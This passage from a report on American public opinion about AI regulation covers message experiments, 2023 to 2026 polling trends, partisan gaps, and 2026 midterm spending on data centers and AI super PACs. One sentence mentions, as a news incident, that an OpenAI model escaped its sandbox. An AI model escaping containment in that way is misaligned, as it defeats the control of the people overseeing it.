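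For the off switch, an average message in favour would add 7 points, while an equally effective message against would remove 11. Supporters of popular policies therefore have more to lose than to gain from a debate between equally persuasive sides. But opponents may be less persuasive. In the 2024 experiment, an article praising AI did not significantly change support for regulation. None of the AI experiments described so far tested a direct attack on a particular safety rule, which might work better than praise for the technology.

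Pretreatment could also make a good argument look weak. In the Annenberg survey, 78% of people had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, whereas fewer than 2% of participants in the British climate engineering experiment knew a fair amount about that subject. The control group in an AI experiment today includes people who have already read warnings. If news coverage has already persuaded most participants, another article will have little effect, even though warnings helped to form their opinion.

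But people can hear a lot about AI without hearing every argument. Few people in Engagious's focus groups knew that an OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, for example. News of a particular incident may still change opinions when another general warning wouldn't.

Changes since 2023 suggest that worry has had more room to grow than support for controls. According to Rethink Priorities, a YouGov poll in spring 2023 found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. In September 2026, 73% expressed concern in response to a similar Quinnipiac question. Rethink Priorities estimated in April 2023 that 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. In 2026, 68% supported formal review "like new drugs" in the AI Policy Institute's closest question.

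These comparisons are rough because the pollsters used different samples and wordings. Three months before the Rethink Priorities poll, Monmouth asked almost the same question and found only 55% in favour. Such differences are less likely to explain a 27-point rise in worry, but they could easily have hidden a modest change in policy support.

A headline percentage can also miss a change in how strongly people hold a view. If everyone who was "somewhat" concerned about human survival became "very" concerned, the combined figure would still be 73%. Such a change could matter politically, since people with strong opinions are more likely to act on them. Researchers testing messages on subjects like AI should therefore measure how strongly people hold a view and what they would give up for it, as well as which side they are on.

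Trust in regulators also has room to change. In a Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had changed little since 2023. Frightening messages work better when people believe in the remedy, so evidence that a testing law would work might help a campaign more than another description of the danger.

### Is AI becoming a party issue?

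The best evidence that the parties moved apart in 2026 comes from the question about pace. In late May and early June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll four months later, the figures were 76% and 54%. The gap grew from 5 points to 22, mostly because the Republican share fell.

Two polls by different organisations don't establish a trend, and other results from the year add to the uncertainty. The table adds figures from surveys already mentioned and from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

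| Poll in 2026 | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February–March | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| YouGov, May–June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| AI Policy Institute, June | There should be a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Pew, June | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
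| YouGov, September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| ABC News, October | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| ABC News, October | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |

The gap on regulation was already 24 points in early spring, so the autumn campaign can't have caused all of it. The gaps in general worry do look larger after the summer. By then, President Donald Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposed a slowdown, and Republicans may have followed his lead. Experiments on politicization make that plausible, but these polls can't show what changed anyone's mind.

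Partisanship has affected opinion on some AI questions more than others. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritise human control of AI, and that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. In the Annenberg survey, AI regulation was the least divisive of eight issues on which people compared Trump with Kamala Harris, his Democratic opponent in the 2024 presidential election. The gap was still large, as 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Harris would have handled it better.

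Party division isn't inevitable, however. Across the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied, support for regulating AI did not differ between people on the left and right.

### What did campaign advertising say and achieve?

AI was not voters' main concern in the November 2026 congressional elections. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters cared most about economics, which fits Blue Rose Research's finding in March that AI ranked low. But AI became an issue for voters through an economic concern, the cost of data centers.

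NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) found that campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million since January on ads that mentioned data centers. The spending was split nearly equally between the parties, and ads for both made much the same argument, that data centers get too many tax breaks and drive up electricity bills. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) put the total at $173 million by the end of October.

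Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies, counted 136 races in which Democrats and their allies ran ads about technology companies or AI (*The AI Election*, 2026). Most of the ads linked the industry to the cost of living or political corruption, and fewer warned of AI's dangers or called for a pause on data centers. Tech Oversight argues that campaigns test messages carefully before buying ads, so their choices are evidence of what works. The ads are at least evidence of what campaign staff thought would win votes, but a message that wins votes won't necessarily build support for AI safety policy.

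Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought more directly over regulation. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, and its donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional races, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

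The largest contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters wanted regulation.

After the primaries, the industry mostly avoided close races. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Republican Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

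A good year for Democrats is a simpler explanation for such defeats than a public verdict on AI regulation. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent in competitive races went to losing candidates. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress. But Stan notes that in the closest races, most Republicans lost whichever AI network supported them. If AI policy had decided those races, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future.

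The votes on data centers are clearer because party labels didn't appear beside the choices. Stan reports that the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters opposed data centers in their own communities. These votes show that people will vote against a nearby project they expect to raise their bills. They were not votes on testing, licensing or shutdown requirements, and a company could satisfy many of the voters by paying for its own electricity.
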